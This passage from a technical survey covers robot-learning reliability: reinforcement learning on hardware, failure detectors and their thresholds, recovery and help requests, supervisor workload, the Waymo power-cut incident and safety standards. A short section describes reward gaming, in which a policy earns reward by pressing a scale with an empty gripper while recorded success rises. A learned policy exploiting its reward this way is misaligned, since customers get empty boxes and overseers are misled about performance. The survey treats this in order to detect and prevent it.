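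The company runs the old policy in about 10% of practice episodes, a method worth copying because it lets developers compare the old and new policies under the same conditions. In one run, the average reward rose from 0.6 to 0.75, but the old policy's reward rose just as much, so the increase came from a change in the surroundings rather than from learning.

Humanoid also claims that it needs only more robot time to reach 100%, because its real results have so far followed the curve of a simulation that reaches 100%. This is much weaker evidence, because the remaining failures may have causes that the simulator leaves out, such as worn gripper pads. Going from 98.9% to the company's target of 99.9% means removing ten of every eleven of those failures. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects most reinforcement learning to happen in simulation, after large-scale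 imitation. Humanoid trains on hardware so that the policy learns with the same friction and gripper speeds that it will have in deployment.

### Success signals that the policy can exploit

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns the reward, even if the developer didn't intend it. If the developer uses a scale under the box to judge whether a pick succeeded, the arm can earn the reward by pressing on the box with an empty gripper. The recorded success rate would then rise while customers received empty boxes. To catch this, the developer should also score a sample of episodes another way, such as by video or a barcode scan at the packing station.

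Some side effects don't change the success rate at first. A policy from the company Humanoid begins each action chunk by copying the movements the robot is still carrying out from the previous one. The reward didn't depend on this copy, so the copy became inaccurate during long training runs, and the errors carried over from chunk to chunk. The idle arm slowly drifted out of place, then the movements began to oscillate and training broke down. The company fixed this by also training the policy to copy accurately. A developer can spot such drift early by logging the position of joints that should be still.

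Labelling errors do more harm as the policy improves. If a policy fails in 1% of episodes and people mislabel 2.31% of all episodes, the rate in the Toyota study, about 70% of the episodes labelled as failures would be successes. Training on those labels would discourage movements that worked. When a policy succeeds in nearly 99% of episodes, it is therefore worth checking every reported failure a second time.

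The reward also determines how much extra risk of failure a policy will accept to save time. Recap subtracts one point for each time step and a large fixed amount for a failure. If that amount equalled the penalty for 60 seconds of steps, a policy that maximised the reward would accept up to 1.7 percentage points more risk of failure to save one second. That is about eight times the total failure rate allowed for the picking arm. To keep the extra risk below 0.2 percentage points, the failure penalty would have to equal at least 500 seconds of steps. In tests, this tradeoff shows up as shorter episodes on average and more drops or collisions, so the developer should count each kind of failure before and after practice and weight the counts by severity.

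### Lost skills and narrower behaviour

Practice on one task can damage others that share the same weights. Detecting this damage requires repeating the old tests on tasks the robot did not practise. Humanoid's results are encouraging. After training on bottles, its policy handed over snack cans at a 40% higher hourly rate and soft bags at a 13% higher rate, and it still used whichever arm the instruction named. The ring-moving robot practised only grasping, yet it could still place the rings on the conveyor. However, all of these tasks closely resemble the practised one. *RL Token* limits the risk by leaving the large model unchanged, so only the practised stage can get worse.

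Practice can also make a policy settle on one way of doing a task. If going left around a cup works slightly more often, the policy may stop going right. This can improve reliability because successive action chunks no longer conflict, but the policy may then fail when an object blocks the left side. To check for this loss of variety, the developer can repeat the single-image test for sampling noise on the old and new policies and compare how many routes each produces. She can then block the new policy's most common route on the real robot to see whether it takes another.

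Neither company's method searches widely for new strategies. Amin and colleagues say theirs depends mostly on random variation in the policy and on operators' corrections, and Humanoid says the gain on soft bags was small partly because the bags need a grasp the robot never practised. Practice can also make a policy reliable only from the starting positions it used. In *RL Token*, success rates were lower when the robot performed the whole task than when it began just before the difficult stage, because errors in the earlier stages carried over. The acceptance test for each newly trained model should therefore run the complete task and include starting positions not used in practice.

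## Detecting a failure while the robot is working

Practice and correction lower the failure rate, but some failures remain. A failure detector can flag failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, but its alarm must come early enough for someone to act. For example, if a packet slips out of the gripper on the way to the box, an alarm lets someone pick it up before the empty box ships.

Most detectors calculate a score each time the policy plans a new action chunk, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They can miss a failure or flag an episode that would have succeeded. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Another common measure, called the ranking score here, is the share of success-failure pairs that the detector puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 on both.

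### Unfamiliar observations

Policies fail more often in conditions unlike their training, so a detector can look for unfamiliar images. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) does this with two small neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful episodes. The match is worse on observations unlike those, so the gap between the two outputs measures how unfamiliar an observation is. The method, called FIPER, adds up the gaps over a short window of recent decisions, because a single odd image seldom ruins an episode.

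A robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar scene. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), simulated robots closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes in 41% of episodes. Three detectors that measured only how much the scene resembled earlier ones wrongly flagged all of those successes as failures.

FIPER therefore also measures the uncertainty in the policy's actions. It samples a batch of action chunks from the same observation and computes the entropy of the planned hand positions at each future time step. Entropy is low when the positions fall into a few tight groups and high when they spread out. If half the chunks go left around a cup and half go right, the variance is large but the entropy is low, because the positions form two tight groups. FIPER raises an alarm only when unfamiliarity and entropy are both unusually high.

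Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. It needed only successful episodes, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. It flagged 91% of failures but also 35% of successes. On average, it flagged failures 30% of the way through the time allowed. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, it flagged all the failures and 95% of the successes. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair.

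### Disagreement between successive chunks

A policy that keeps changing its plan, for example by switching between two routes round a cup, is likely to fail. Agia and colleagues detect this with a score called STAC, which is half of a system called Sentinel. If a policy predicts a chunk of 50 actions and executes 20 before predicting the next chunk, the remaining 30 cover the same period as the first 30 of the new chunk. STAC samples many versions of both chunks and measures how far apart the two sets are over that period. Comparing sets, rather than single samples, avoids counting random variation as a change of plan. If a policy has a 70% chance of going left at both moments, its plan hasn't changed, even though one sample from each moment might go in opposite directions.

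STAC adds up these distances from the start of the episode and raises an alarm when the total is higher than in nearly all successful episodes. On the box-closing task, it flagged 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successes. The alarms came after about 7 seconds on average with familiar boxes and 15 seconds with unfamiliar ones.

The method needs overlapping chunks, so it can't monitor OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time, or Cowling's ACT models, which executed every chunk in full. It also misses policies that are consistently wrong. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it flagged only 44% of them. It would probably have missed Cowling's frozen SmolVLA arms too, because consecutive plans to stay still agree with each other. The total also keeps growing with time, and failed episodes tend to last longer than successful ones. Römer and colleagues found that running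 totals detect failures mainly by this extra length, so the alarms come late.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) uses only the one chunk that the policy produces anyway. It calculates the mean squared difference between successive chunks where they overlap, and the overall size of the planned commands, since oversized corrections often precede a failure. A small network with a memory of earlier decisions turns these numbers, the elapsed time and a description of the task into a probability of failure. Unlike STAC, it has to be trained on failures as well as successes, and the main comparison used 50 episodes per task. Each calculation takes about 3 milliseconds. Its ranking score a quarter of the way through the episode averaged 0.76 over nine simulated tests, compared with 0.71 for the next best detector.

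### The policy's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) detects failures from the policy's internal activations. When the vision-language-action model π0-FAST failed at different simulated tasks, the activations in its last layer moved into the same region. In one episode, this happened when the robot dropped a pot halfway through. The SAFE detector is a small network that takes these activations and outputs a failure score in under a millisecond. It learns from successful and failed episodes of several tasks, with one label per episode.

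On tasks left out of its training, the better of SAFE's two versions had an average ranking score of 0.78 in simulation, against 0.74 for the best alternative. The probabilities that two of the policies assigned to their own actions predicted failure poorly, with average scores of 0.54 to 0.62 on the same kind of test. The real-robot tests used 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, with three tasks held out at a time. SAFE did best there too, though one version only roughly matched a simpler method that compares the policy's activity with stored examples.

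Labeling each episode only as a success or a failure takes little work, but it is inaccurate. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the good grasp is labeled a failure too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, May 2026) addresses this with two training objectives. The first trains the detector to give a failed episode a higher peak failure score than a successful one. The second finds the sharpest rise in the score during a failed episode and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. The detector thus learns roughly when the failure began without anyone labeling that moment.

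On unseen tasks with a real arm running π0.5, this achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.91 with cubes and 0.97 with kitchen objects, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for SAFE. On the cube tasks used in training, SAFE scored slightly higher, with 0.99 compared with 0.97. Park and colleagues averaged their results over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15–25% of successful episodes, which is far more than a warehouse would accept.

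### Task progress judged from video

The other half of Sentinel is for policies that fail consistently, such as one that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. It periodically sends the images so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit to a vision-language model. The model reasons about the robot's progress and outputs whether the robot is failing. It needs the times to distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one. It also needs the full sequence of images, since GPT-4o flagged every box-closing episode as a failure when it received only one image.

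Where most failures were consistent ones, the two halves of Sentinel together flagged 93% of them, at the cost of 7% more false alarms. On a real chair-pushing task with ten successes and ten failures, STAC flagged eight failures, the video check the nine mentioned earlier, and the combination all ten, with one false alarm. (As with any perfect score in ten trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.)

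GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, enough time for the picking arm to make almost two more picks. Newer models can be faster. Park and colleagues ran the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on their own graphics processor, and it took 2.3 seconds per answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.84 for their own detector. The comparison put the video check at a disadvantage, because one mistaken answer was enough to flag a whole episode. A larger model might also do better.

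### Predicted futures

The same image can be normal or a sign of failure, depending on the stage of the task. A cup on the table is expected before the grasp and after the robot has put the cup down, but if the arm has just lifted, it means the grasp missed. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a world model that takes the last eight camera frames and the planned action chunk. The model predicts the near future as a list of numbers that summarise the scene, rather than as a video. A second network, trained with one success or failure label per episode, takes the sequence of predictions since the start of the episode and outputs a failure score.

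Foresight did best on long tasks. In simulated household chores that averaged more than 8,500 steps, its balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best competing detector. The gap in ranking score was smaller, 0.76 to 0.72. Some of the lead in balanced accuracy may come from using each detector's best-performing threshold setting. On real robots, Foresight's ranking score was between 0.79 and 0.93 for four policies, and it came first for three of them. Zhang and colleagues warn that the world model is hard to run on a robot, especially for fast movements, because it is slow and needs a lot of computation.

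### Setting the threshold

All these scores need a threshold, which developers usually set with conformal prediction. The developer runs the policy until she has n successful episodes that the detector did not train on, and records the highest score in each. She then chooses α, the share of successful episodes she is willing to flag by mistake. When the n recorded scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

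With 99 episodes and α = 5%, this is position 95. If the next successful episode comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, counting its own. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the five highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit covers the whole episode because the calculation uses each episode's highest score at any moment.

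The number of episodes limits how low a false alarm rate the method can guarantee. With 99 episodes, the lowest is 1%, with the highest score as the threshold. Guaranteeing 0.1% takes 999 episodes. With ten, as in the chair-pushing test, the lowest is one in eleven, or about 9%. The 5% rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 episodes she might have collected. For her set, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 10%.

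Several of the detectors described here change their threshold during the episode because scores tend to rise or fall as a task goes on. They have the same kind of guarantee.

The guarantee applies only to false alarms. A detector that gave each episode a random score would also satisfy it, and would flag 5% of successes and 5% of failures. To find out how many failures a detector misses, the developer has to test it on failed episodes.

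The guarantee also fails when conditions change. The three detectors that flagged every success with unfamiliar boxes flagged only 2–5% of successes with familiar ones at the same thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER with a threshold that has the guarantee, set to allow 5.5% false alarms on average. It flagged 16% of successes, probably because many test episodes had changed objects or positions. (FIPER's main results use a more sensitive threshold without the guarantee.) A site that gets new packaging should therefore collect new successful episodes and set the threshold again.

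### How much warning an alarm gives

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Published detection times are hard to compare because some are in seconds from the start of the episode and others are a share of its length. Neither measure shows whether anyone still had time to intervene. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

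*SAFE* and Park and colleagues also compare alarms with the moment the failure began. In *SAFE*, people marked when each simulated failure happened or when someone should have stepped in, and the detector often raised the alarm around that time or earlier. But in one real-robot episode shown in the paper, the alarm came after the object had slipped out of the gripper. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure from video, and their alarms came close to those times.

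Even an alarm at the start of the failure may be too late. If a glass takes half a second to slip and the policy plans a new chunk every 0.4 seconds, the detector calculates only one or two scores before the glass falls. A developer should mark the last moment when stopping would have prevented the damage, so that later alarms can be excluded from the count.

### Conflicting results for the same detector

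The papers report different performance for some detectors, even with the same policy and tasks. SAFE has two versions. SAFE-MLP scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, while SAFE-LSTM has a memory. The SAFE figures below are for tasks used in training.

| Detector and test | Measure | Original paper | Later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP, π0-FAST on ten long LIBERO tasks | Ranking score | 0.90 (*SAFE*) | 0.52 (Zhang and colleagues) |
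| SAFE-LSTM, same policy and tasks | Ranking score | 0.93 (*SAFE*) | 0.91 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| STAC, pushing a T-shaped block | Balanced accuracy | over 0.90 (Agia and colleagues) | 0.71 (Römer and colleagues) |

The results for SAFE-LSTM nearly match, so the recorded episodes are unlikely to explain the gap for SAFE-MLP. It seems more likely that Zhang and colleagues trained or implemented SAFE-MLP differently. Park and colleagues found the opposite order with OpenVLA on tasks used in training, where SAFE-MLP had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and SAFE-LSTM had 0.67.

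The two STAC results come from the same recorded episodes, but Römer and colleagues chose each detector's settings to favor early alarms and averaged over ten thresholds, while Agia and colleagues used a single threshold. STAC also did no better than chance with π0 in *SAFE*, where it drew ten samples per decision instead of the original 256. A simplified version with one sample scored much higher, about 0.69, so the poor result may be due to how the method was adapted.

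In all five papers, the researchers' own method performed best overall. A developer choosing between detectors should therefore test them on recordings of her own robot.

### False alarms when failures are rare

A detector that looks accurate in these tests can still produce mostly false alarms on a good robot, because failures are much more common in the tests. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of 1,000 episodes, and a detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes. The detector raises 18 true alarms for the 20 failures and 49 false alarms for the 980 successes, so only 27% of its alarms are real. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.925, better than most of the results above.

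The balance gets worse as the policy improves. The table shows the same detector with three policies, per 1,000 episodes.

| Failure rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 20 |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% | 0.2 |

At 0.2%, the picking arm would raise about 25 false alarms an hour, but its site can spare someone for only one intervention. For at least half of its alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most 0.18% of successes. If FIPER matched its average results on the policy that fails in 2% of episodes, it would raise about 18 true alarms and 343 false ones. FIPER would probably do better in ordinary use, where fewer scenes are unfamiliar.

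Whether a detector is still worth having depends on the penalty for a missed failure. With the earlier penalties of 1 for a call for help and 50 for a silent failure, the 20 failures give a total penalty of 1,000 without a detector. With it, 67 alarms and two missed failures give a total of 167, so the detector is well worth its false alarms. These totals assume that every true alarm comes in time to prevent the damage. Under that assumption, the detector raises the total penalty once the failure rate drops below about 0.11%, or below about 1.4% if the penalty for a silent failure is only 5.

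A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a fast detector raises the 67 alarms and a slower one, such as a video check, then examines each with the same accuracy. If their errors are independent, about 16 true alarms and 2.5 false ones remain, so 87% are real. The pair catches 81% of failures instead of 90%, and the robot has to pause for the second check. The benefit is smaller if both detectors make mistakes for the same reason, such as unusual lighting.

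Rare failures also make a detector hard to test. If a detector catches 18 of 20 failures, the interval for its detection rate is 70% to 97%, the same as for the earlier 18 successes in 20 trials. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the picking arm takes about 20 hours to produce 20 failures, and the home robot that fails once a week takes 20 weeks.

### Choosing a detector

The choice of detection method depends mostly on whether the developer has recordings of failures, whether she can read the policy's internal activity, and how much computing time the robot can spare.

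| Detector | Episodes needed | Access to the policy | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Successes | Image encoder and many sampled chunks | Sampling at every decision |
| STAC | Successes | Many sampled chunks | Sampling at every decision |
| Sentinel's video check | None for training | None | Seconds per answer |
| ActProbe | Successes and failures | Planned chunks | About 3 ms |
| SAFE, Hide-and-Seek | Successes and failures | Internal activity | About 1 ms or less |
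| Foresight | Successes and failures | Planned chunks | A large world model |

Sampling several action chunks is fast for small policies but slow for large ones. In *SAFE*, generating ten chunks instead of one took π0 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long. A developer who has only a few successful episodes of a small policy can start with FIPER or STAC, and add a video check for failures that aren't urgent. Once she has a few dozen failures per task, SAFE or Hide-and-Seek is the natural choice if she can read the policy's internal activity, and ActProbe is if the vendor gives her only the policy's outputs. Foresight's overhead is easier to justify on tasks with many stages.

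A detector that works on familiar tasks usually does worse on new ones. On the real cube tasks, SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy dropped from 0.99 to 0.80, and Hide-and-Seek's from 0.97 to 0.91. In simulation with π0.5, Hide-and-Seek's dropped from 0.86 to 0.71.

Switching policies can hurt a detector's performance more. When Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on episodes of π0.5 and tested it on ACT, the ranking score was 0.94, but when they trained it on ACT and tested it on π0.5, the score was 0.56, close to guessing. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes that ACT doesn't. If the robot has to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, π0.5 may miss the lion, take the banana and go back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT may treat the missed lion as the start of a failure. A retrained policy that has learned to recover could cause the same problem, so its developer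 should test the detector again along with the policy.

There is very little evidence that a detector works on a new robot without further training. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on a simulated arm and tested it on a real humanoid doing two new picking tasks. It was right in 6 of 12 trials on one task and 5 of 12 on the other, while two other detectors were right in zero to three trials per task. If one detector always raised the alarm and another never did, one of them would be right in at least 6 of any 12 trials. ActProbe did no better than the better of those two on either task, so a buyer shouldn't rely on a detector trained on another robot until she has tested it on hers.

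## Stopping, asking for help and recovering

After an alarm, a robot can retry the step, back up to a position the policy knows, hand over to a simpler controller, ask a person for help, or stop. The developer should assign a response to each kind of failure in the catalogue before deployment, because the robot may have less than a second to choose.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on who is nearby, how much time is left, whether the robot can undo a mistake and what it is holding. It can check these in a fixed order:

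1. If a person is within reach of the robot or its load, the robot stops moving towards them. An empty arm can brake where it is. An arm holding a hot pan has to keep its grip as well.
2. If damage would happen before anyone could answer, the robot carries out a simple movement that the developer has programmed and tested, such as lowering a slipping glass to the table.
3. If there is time but a wrong movement would be permanent, as in cutting or pouring, the robot holds still and asks.
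4. If the robot can undo the step, it tries again. It first returns to a known pose if the arm has ended up somewhere unusual.
5. If the second attempt fails too, the robot uses a recovery made for that failure, or asks if it has none.
6. If nobody answers within a set time, the robot puts down what it is holding and ends the job.

When the picking arm's gripper closes beside an item, nobody is in danger and nothing has moved, so the arm tries again. If it picks up two items, it can lower both back into the bin. It can't repair a crushed carton, so it keeps the carton out of the box and asks for help.

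The limit of two attempts is a guess about when the cause of a failure is likely to persist. A site could allow more if its logs show that retries succeed about as often as other attempts, as they did on Telrandhe and Sharma's arm. The programmed movements should be as simple as possible. A routine that lifts the arm straight up and returns it home doesn't use the camera image, so the shadow that made the policy fail can't affect it.

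### Recovering without a person

A policy can learn to back up if its training data include examples of backing up. In *RaC* (2025), an operator who takes over a failing robot first steers it back to a region covered by the original demonstrations, then demonstrates the correct movement. A coloured overlay on the camera image shows her where the grippers spent most of their time in those demonstrations.

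Moving the arm back is not enough if the failure has changed the scene. For example, a ring caught on the tip of a peg stays there when the arm returns home. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a second policy just for recoveries. A vision-language model monitors the robot, compares recent images with the starting scene and selects a recovery, such as pushing the stuck ring down. The recovery policy carries it out within a time limit. The model then checks whether the scene is workable before the original policy resumes. If no trained recovery applies or the attempt fails, a person demonstrates one, and the recording becomes training data.

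On four real tasks with 20 trials each, the average success rate rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after the researchers retrained the main policy on successful practice and human demonstrations. Adding the recovery policy raised it to 87.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the main policy failing less often. With the recovery policy, successes rose from 62 to 70 in 80 trials, a difference that two equally good systems would show by chance about one time in ten. On one task, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of practice and in none of seven in the fourth. That is a large improvement, but the true takeover rate in the fourth round could still be as high as 35%.

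*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tries to reuse a correction in situations where nobody has demonstrated it. The operator takes over and explains the reason in words, such as keeping the mug upright while placing it. A vision-language model turns the recording and explanation into a rule, written as a small program that specifies when the rule applies and how large the penalty is for breaking it. The main policy then proposes several action chunks, and the robot executes the one with the lowest predicted penalty. With five to eight corrections per task, the robots got 61.0% of the way through real tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next best method. These averages include partial progress on unfinished tasks, so they don't show how many tasks the robots completed. The method can't help if every action chunk the policy proposes is bad.

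Recording recoveries on a robot is slow because someone has to set up each failure first. *EgoRecovery* (2026) reports that filming people as they correct failures with their own hands yields about ten times as many usable recordings per hour. The videos contain no robot commands, so the method still uses 50 recoveries recorded on the robot for each task, alongside 300 filmed ones.

### Asking under a calibrated threshold

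A robot that asks for help whenever it is unsure needs a definition of "unsure". *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gave an early one in a method called KnowNo, which applies to the choice of the next step rather than to the robot's movements. A language model lists possible next steps and assigns a confidence to each. The robot discards steps below a threshold, acts if exactly one remains, and otherwise asks a person to choose. Suppose someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 40% to the metal one. With a threshold of 20%, both remain, so the robot asks.

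As with failure detectors, the developer sets the threshold by conformal prediction, using the confidence that the model gave to the right answer in each of 400 scenarios. If she will accept failure in 15% of new scenarios, the right answer must pass the threshold in at least 85% of them. For a task with several steps, she uses the lowest confidence that the model gave to any correct step. The guarantee requires that conditions stay the same, that people always answer correctly, and that the robot can carry out whatever step they choose.

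Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to movements in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their system, R2-VLA, uses a small network to predict how far the policy's next action chunk is from what an expert would do. If this difference exceeds a threshold, the expert chooses the chunk. To set the threshold, the researchers run complete episodes with each candidate value and count the failures. They keep the values with few enough failures to statistically rule out a success rate below the target, then choose the one that led to the fewest requests to the expert.

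The table shows how much success each system gained and how often it had to ask.

| System and test | Success without help | Success with help | Share of decisions with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, sorting toy food with a real arm | 38% | 74% | 58% |
| R2-VLA with MiniVLA, simulation | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| R2-VLA with OpenVLA, simulation | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| R2-VLA with π0-FAST, simulation | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

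These systems ask for help far too often for use in a warehouse. KnowNo needed help in 92% of its trials. With π0-FAST, an episode of 20 decisions would involve about ten requests, and more than a quarter of the episodes would still fail. On the longest tasks, the expert, which was another trained policy, made two thirds of the decisions, and the success rate was only 42.7%. A competent person might do better than that policy, but nobody could take over a robot for one second at a time all day.

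About two thirds of π0-FAST's gain came from asking for help at the right moments, since its success rate was 65.5% when it asked equally often but at random. The policy asked less often once the researchers gave it the expert's earlier answers as examples. Each of these updates changes the policy's behaviour, so they reset the threshold using new episodes each time.

Calibration requires many episodes at the reliability a warehouse needs. The targets in these tests were success rates of 35% to 80%. To certify a failure rate below 0.2%, a developer would need about 2,650 episodes without a failure for any threshold she wanted to use, if she compared ten thresholds and allowed an overall 5% chance of error.

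A robot can be unsure in situations where a person couldn't help either. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to work. Twenty people each supervised the robot for three ten-minute periods, one with this method, one with fixed rules and one without alerts, while also checking photographs of objects it had found. The fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

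The learned method raised an average of 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 for the fixed rules, and the robot explored 14% more ground. People also rated their workload as lower. After 63% of the learned method's alerts, someone intervened and the robot then made progress, compared with 47% under the fixed rules. These results are better evidence than the simulations because real people responded to the alerts. But they concern navigation, where a wrong response usually only wastes time.

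### How many robots one person can supervise

Human help can make up for a weak policy only when the robot signals the failure and the failure can wait for a response, though developers sometimes argue that having a person who can step in makes such a policy good enough to deploy. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the robot took 11 seconds on average to resume after a learned alert, which is too slow to save a glass that slips in half a second.

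A person's attention limits how many robots they can supervise. Even with only one robot, the participants found it hard to divide their attention between it and the photographs. At 10.7 alerts in ten minutes, that robot would send about 64 alerts an hour, which would occupy the supervisor for about 12 minutes if each took the full 11 seconds.

One person can supervise several robots if they rarely need help at the same time. In a 14-minute session with four of the Recova stations, a person was in control for 11% of the combined station time, so one person doing all the work would have been busy for 44% of the session.

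Suppose one person supervises four picking arms. Each arm makes 500 picks per hour of working time and signals 90% of its failures. Requests for help arrive at random and take a minute on average to resolve. An arm is idle while it waits. The table uses the standard queueing formula for machines that share one repairer.

| Policy | Requests per arm per working hour | Time the supervisor is busy | Time the arms are working |
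|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in 5% of picks | 22.5 | 83% | 55% |
| Fails in 2% of picks | 9 | 49% | 82% |
| Fails in 0.2%, with false alarms in 1% of successful picks | 5.9 | 35% | 89% |
| Fails in 0.2%, without false alarms | 0.9 | 6% | 98% |

With the weakest policy, the site pays for four arms and a nearly full-time supervisor but gets the output of 2.2 arms, along with five or six silent failures an hour that the supervisor can't prevent. With the best policy, one person could look after 30 arms and be busy less than half the time. If the failure detector also raised false alarms on 1% of successful picks, those 30 arms would need about three people. Human backup therefore works best for policies that are already good, provided that the failure detector is also good.

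The calculation assumes that the arms fail independently. If a new kind of packaging makes all 30 arms ask for help in the same minute, the last one waits half an hour.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis needed help at once. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers lost electricity and that videos showed several taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

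Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's own account of the power cut. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. With so many signals out, requests spiked and a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets, making the congestion worse. As the power cut continued and officials urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. The service resumed by Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

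Waymo doesn't say how many cars stalled or how long they waited, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 crossings. The backlog may also be only part of the explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and a car without a connection can't get an answer however many people are on duty. Waymo doesn't mention the network outage in its account.

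Such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose 70 people, about as many as Waymo has on duty, serve 1,000 cars in one city and take 30 seconds per answer. If each car requests help after every ten minutes of driving, someone is almost always free. If a power cut makes the cars request help after every five minutes of driving, the staff reach their limit of 140 answers a minute, and about 300 cars are standing still at any moment.

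Waymo writes that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but not in an emergency with a different cause. A developer can prepare for such emergencies by simulating every robot requesting help at once with nobody answering, and checking where the robots end up. A car that can still drive safely should leave the junction before it waits for an answer.

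### When stopping is dangerous

The stalled cars probably posed little danger to their passengers, but they could have blocked a fire engine. Stopping is safe only if the robot can stay where it is without harming anyone.

A walking robot has a more basic problem, because it needs power to stay upright. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion piece, points out that a wheeled warehouse robot stays put when its battery runs out, while a two-legged one falls over. Two-legged robots can weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kg), and an emergency stop that cuts the power could drop one on the person who pressed the button. A safer design would keep enough energy in reserve to crouch or sit down before switching off. That doesn't help if a motor fails, so people would also need to stay at least the robot's height away.

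Safety standards do not yet properly cover robots that balance actively. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, excludes them. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation but not the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that balance on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so its requirements can still change. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 and should take three years. A buyer who is offered a "certified" walking robot before mid-2028 should ask which standard the certificate refers to.

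### A protective layer independent of the policy

If a robot can stop safely, a separate protective layer can limit the harm from any mistake its policy makes. This layer typically consists of limits on speed and force, sensors that detect people, and an emergency stop. It can slow or stop the motors, and the policy can't override it.

The required distances follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, and the sensor and brakes together need half a second to stop the arm. The gap can shrink by up to 1.3 metres in that time, so the sensor has to react when the person is further away than that. An engineer can test this with a stopwatch and a tape measure, whatever the policy has learned. If a policy takes a new image only every 0.4 seconds, the person could come 64 centimetres closer before the policy could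 detect her.

The safety layer should have its own sensors and computer. If it shared a camera with the policy, glare could hide a person from both. Keeping the layer separate also makes retraining easier, because a new checkpoint doesn't change the part that protects people. EHS Today argues that the layer's logic should also be fixed and verifiable, since nobody fully understands how a learned system will behave in every situation.

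A fixed rule causes some unnecessary stops. A scanner that stops the arm for anything within 1.3 metres will also stop it for a passing trolley, which a learned system could tell apart from a person. The developer can still use the learned system to slow the arm early, which avoids some of the stops, as long as it can't cancel a stop.

A safety function's performance level, defined in ISO 13849, rates how dependable the function is, including when parts of it fail. Buyers should ask for the level of each function separately, because a robot with a dependable emergency stop may still have an unreliable force limit. They should also ask whether an industrial arm meets the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 or an older one. In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation is replacing the older Machinery Directive, so buyers should check which one the manufacturer's declaration of conformity cites.

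The protective layer covers only the dangers someone has thought of. In 2018, a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. According to EHS Today, the robot did what it was designed to do, but its safety system didn't account for what the robot was carrying. A newer US standard, R15.08 Part 2, requires companies that deploy mobile warehouse robots to assess the risks of each site before installation. For the picking arm, that assessment should include a list of everything that might be in the bins, so that a person can handle aerosols and lithium batteries instead.

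## Measuring reliability in warehouses, factories and homes

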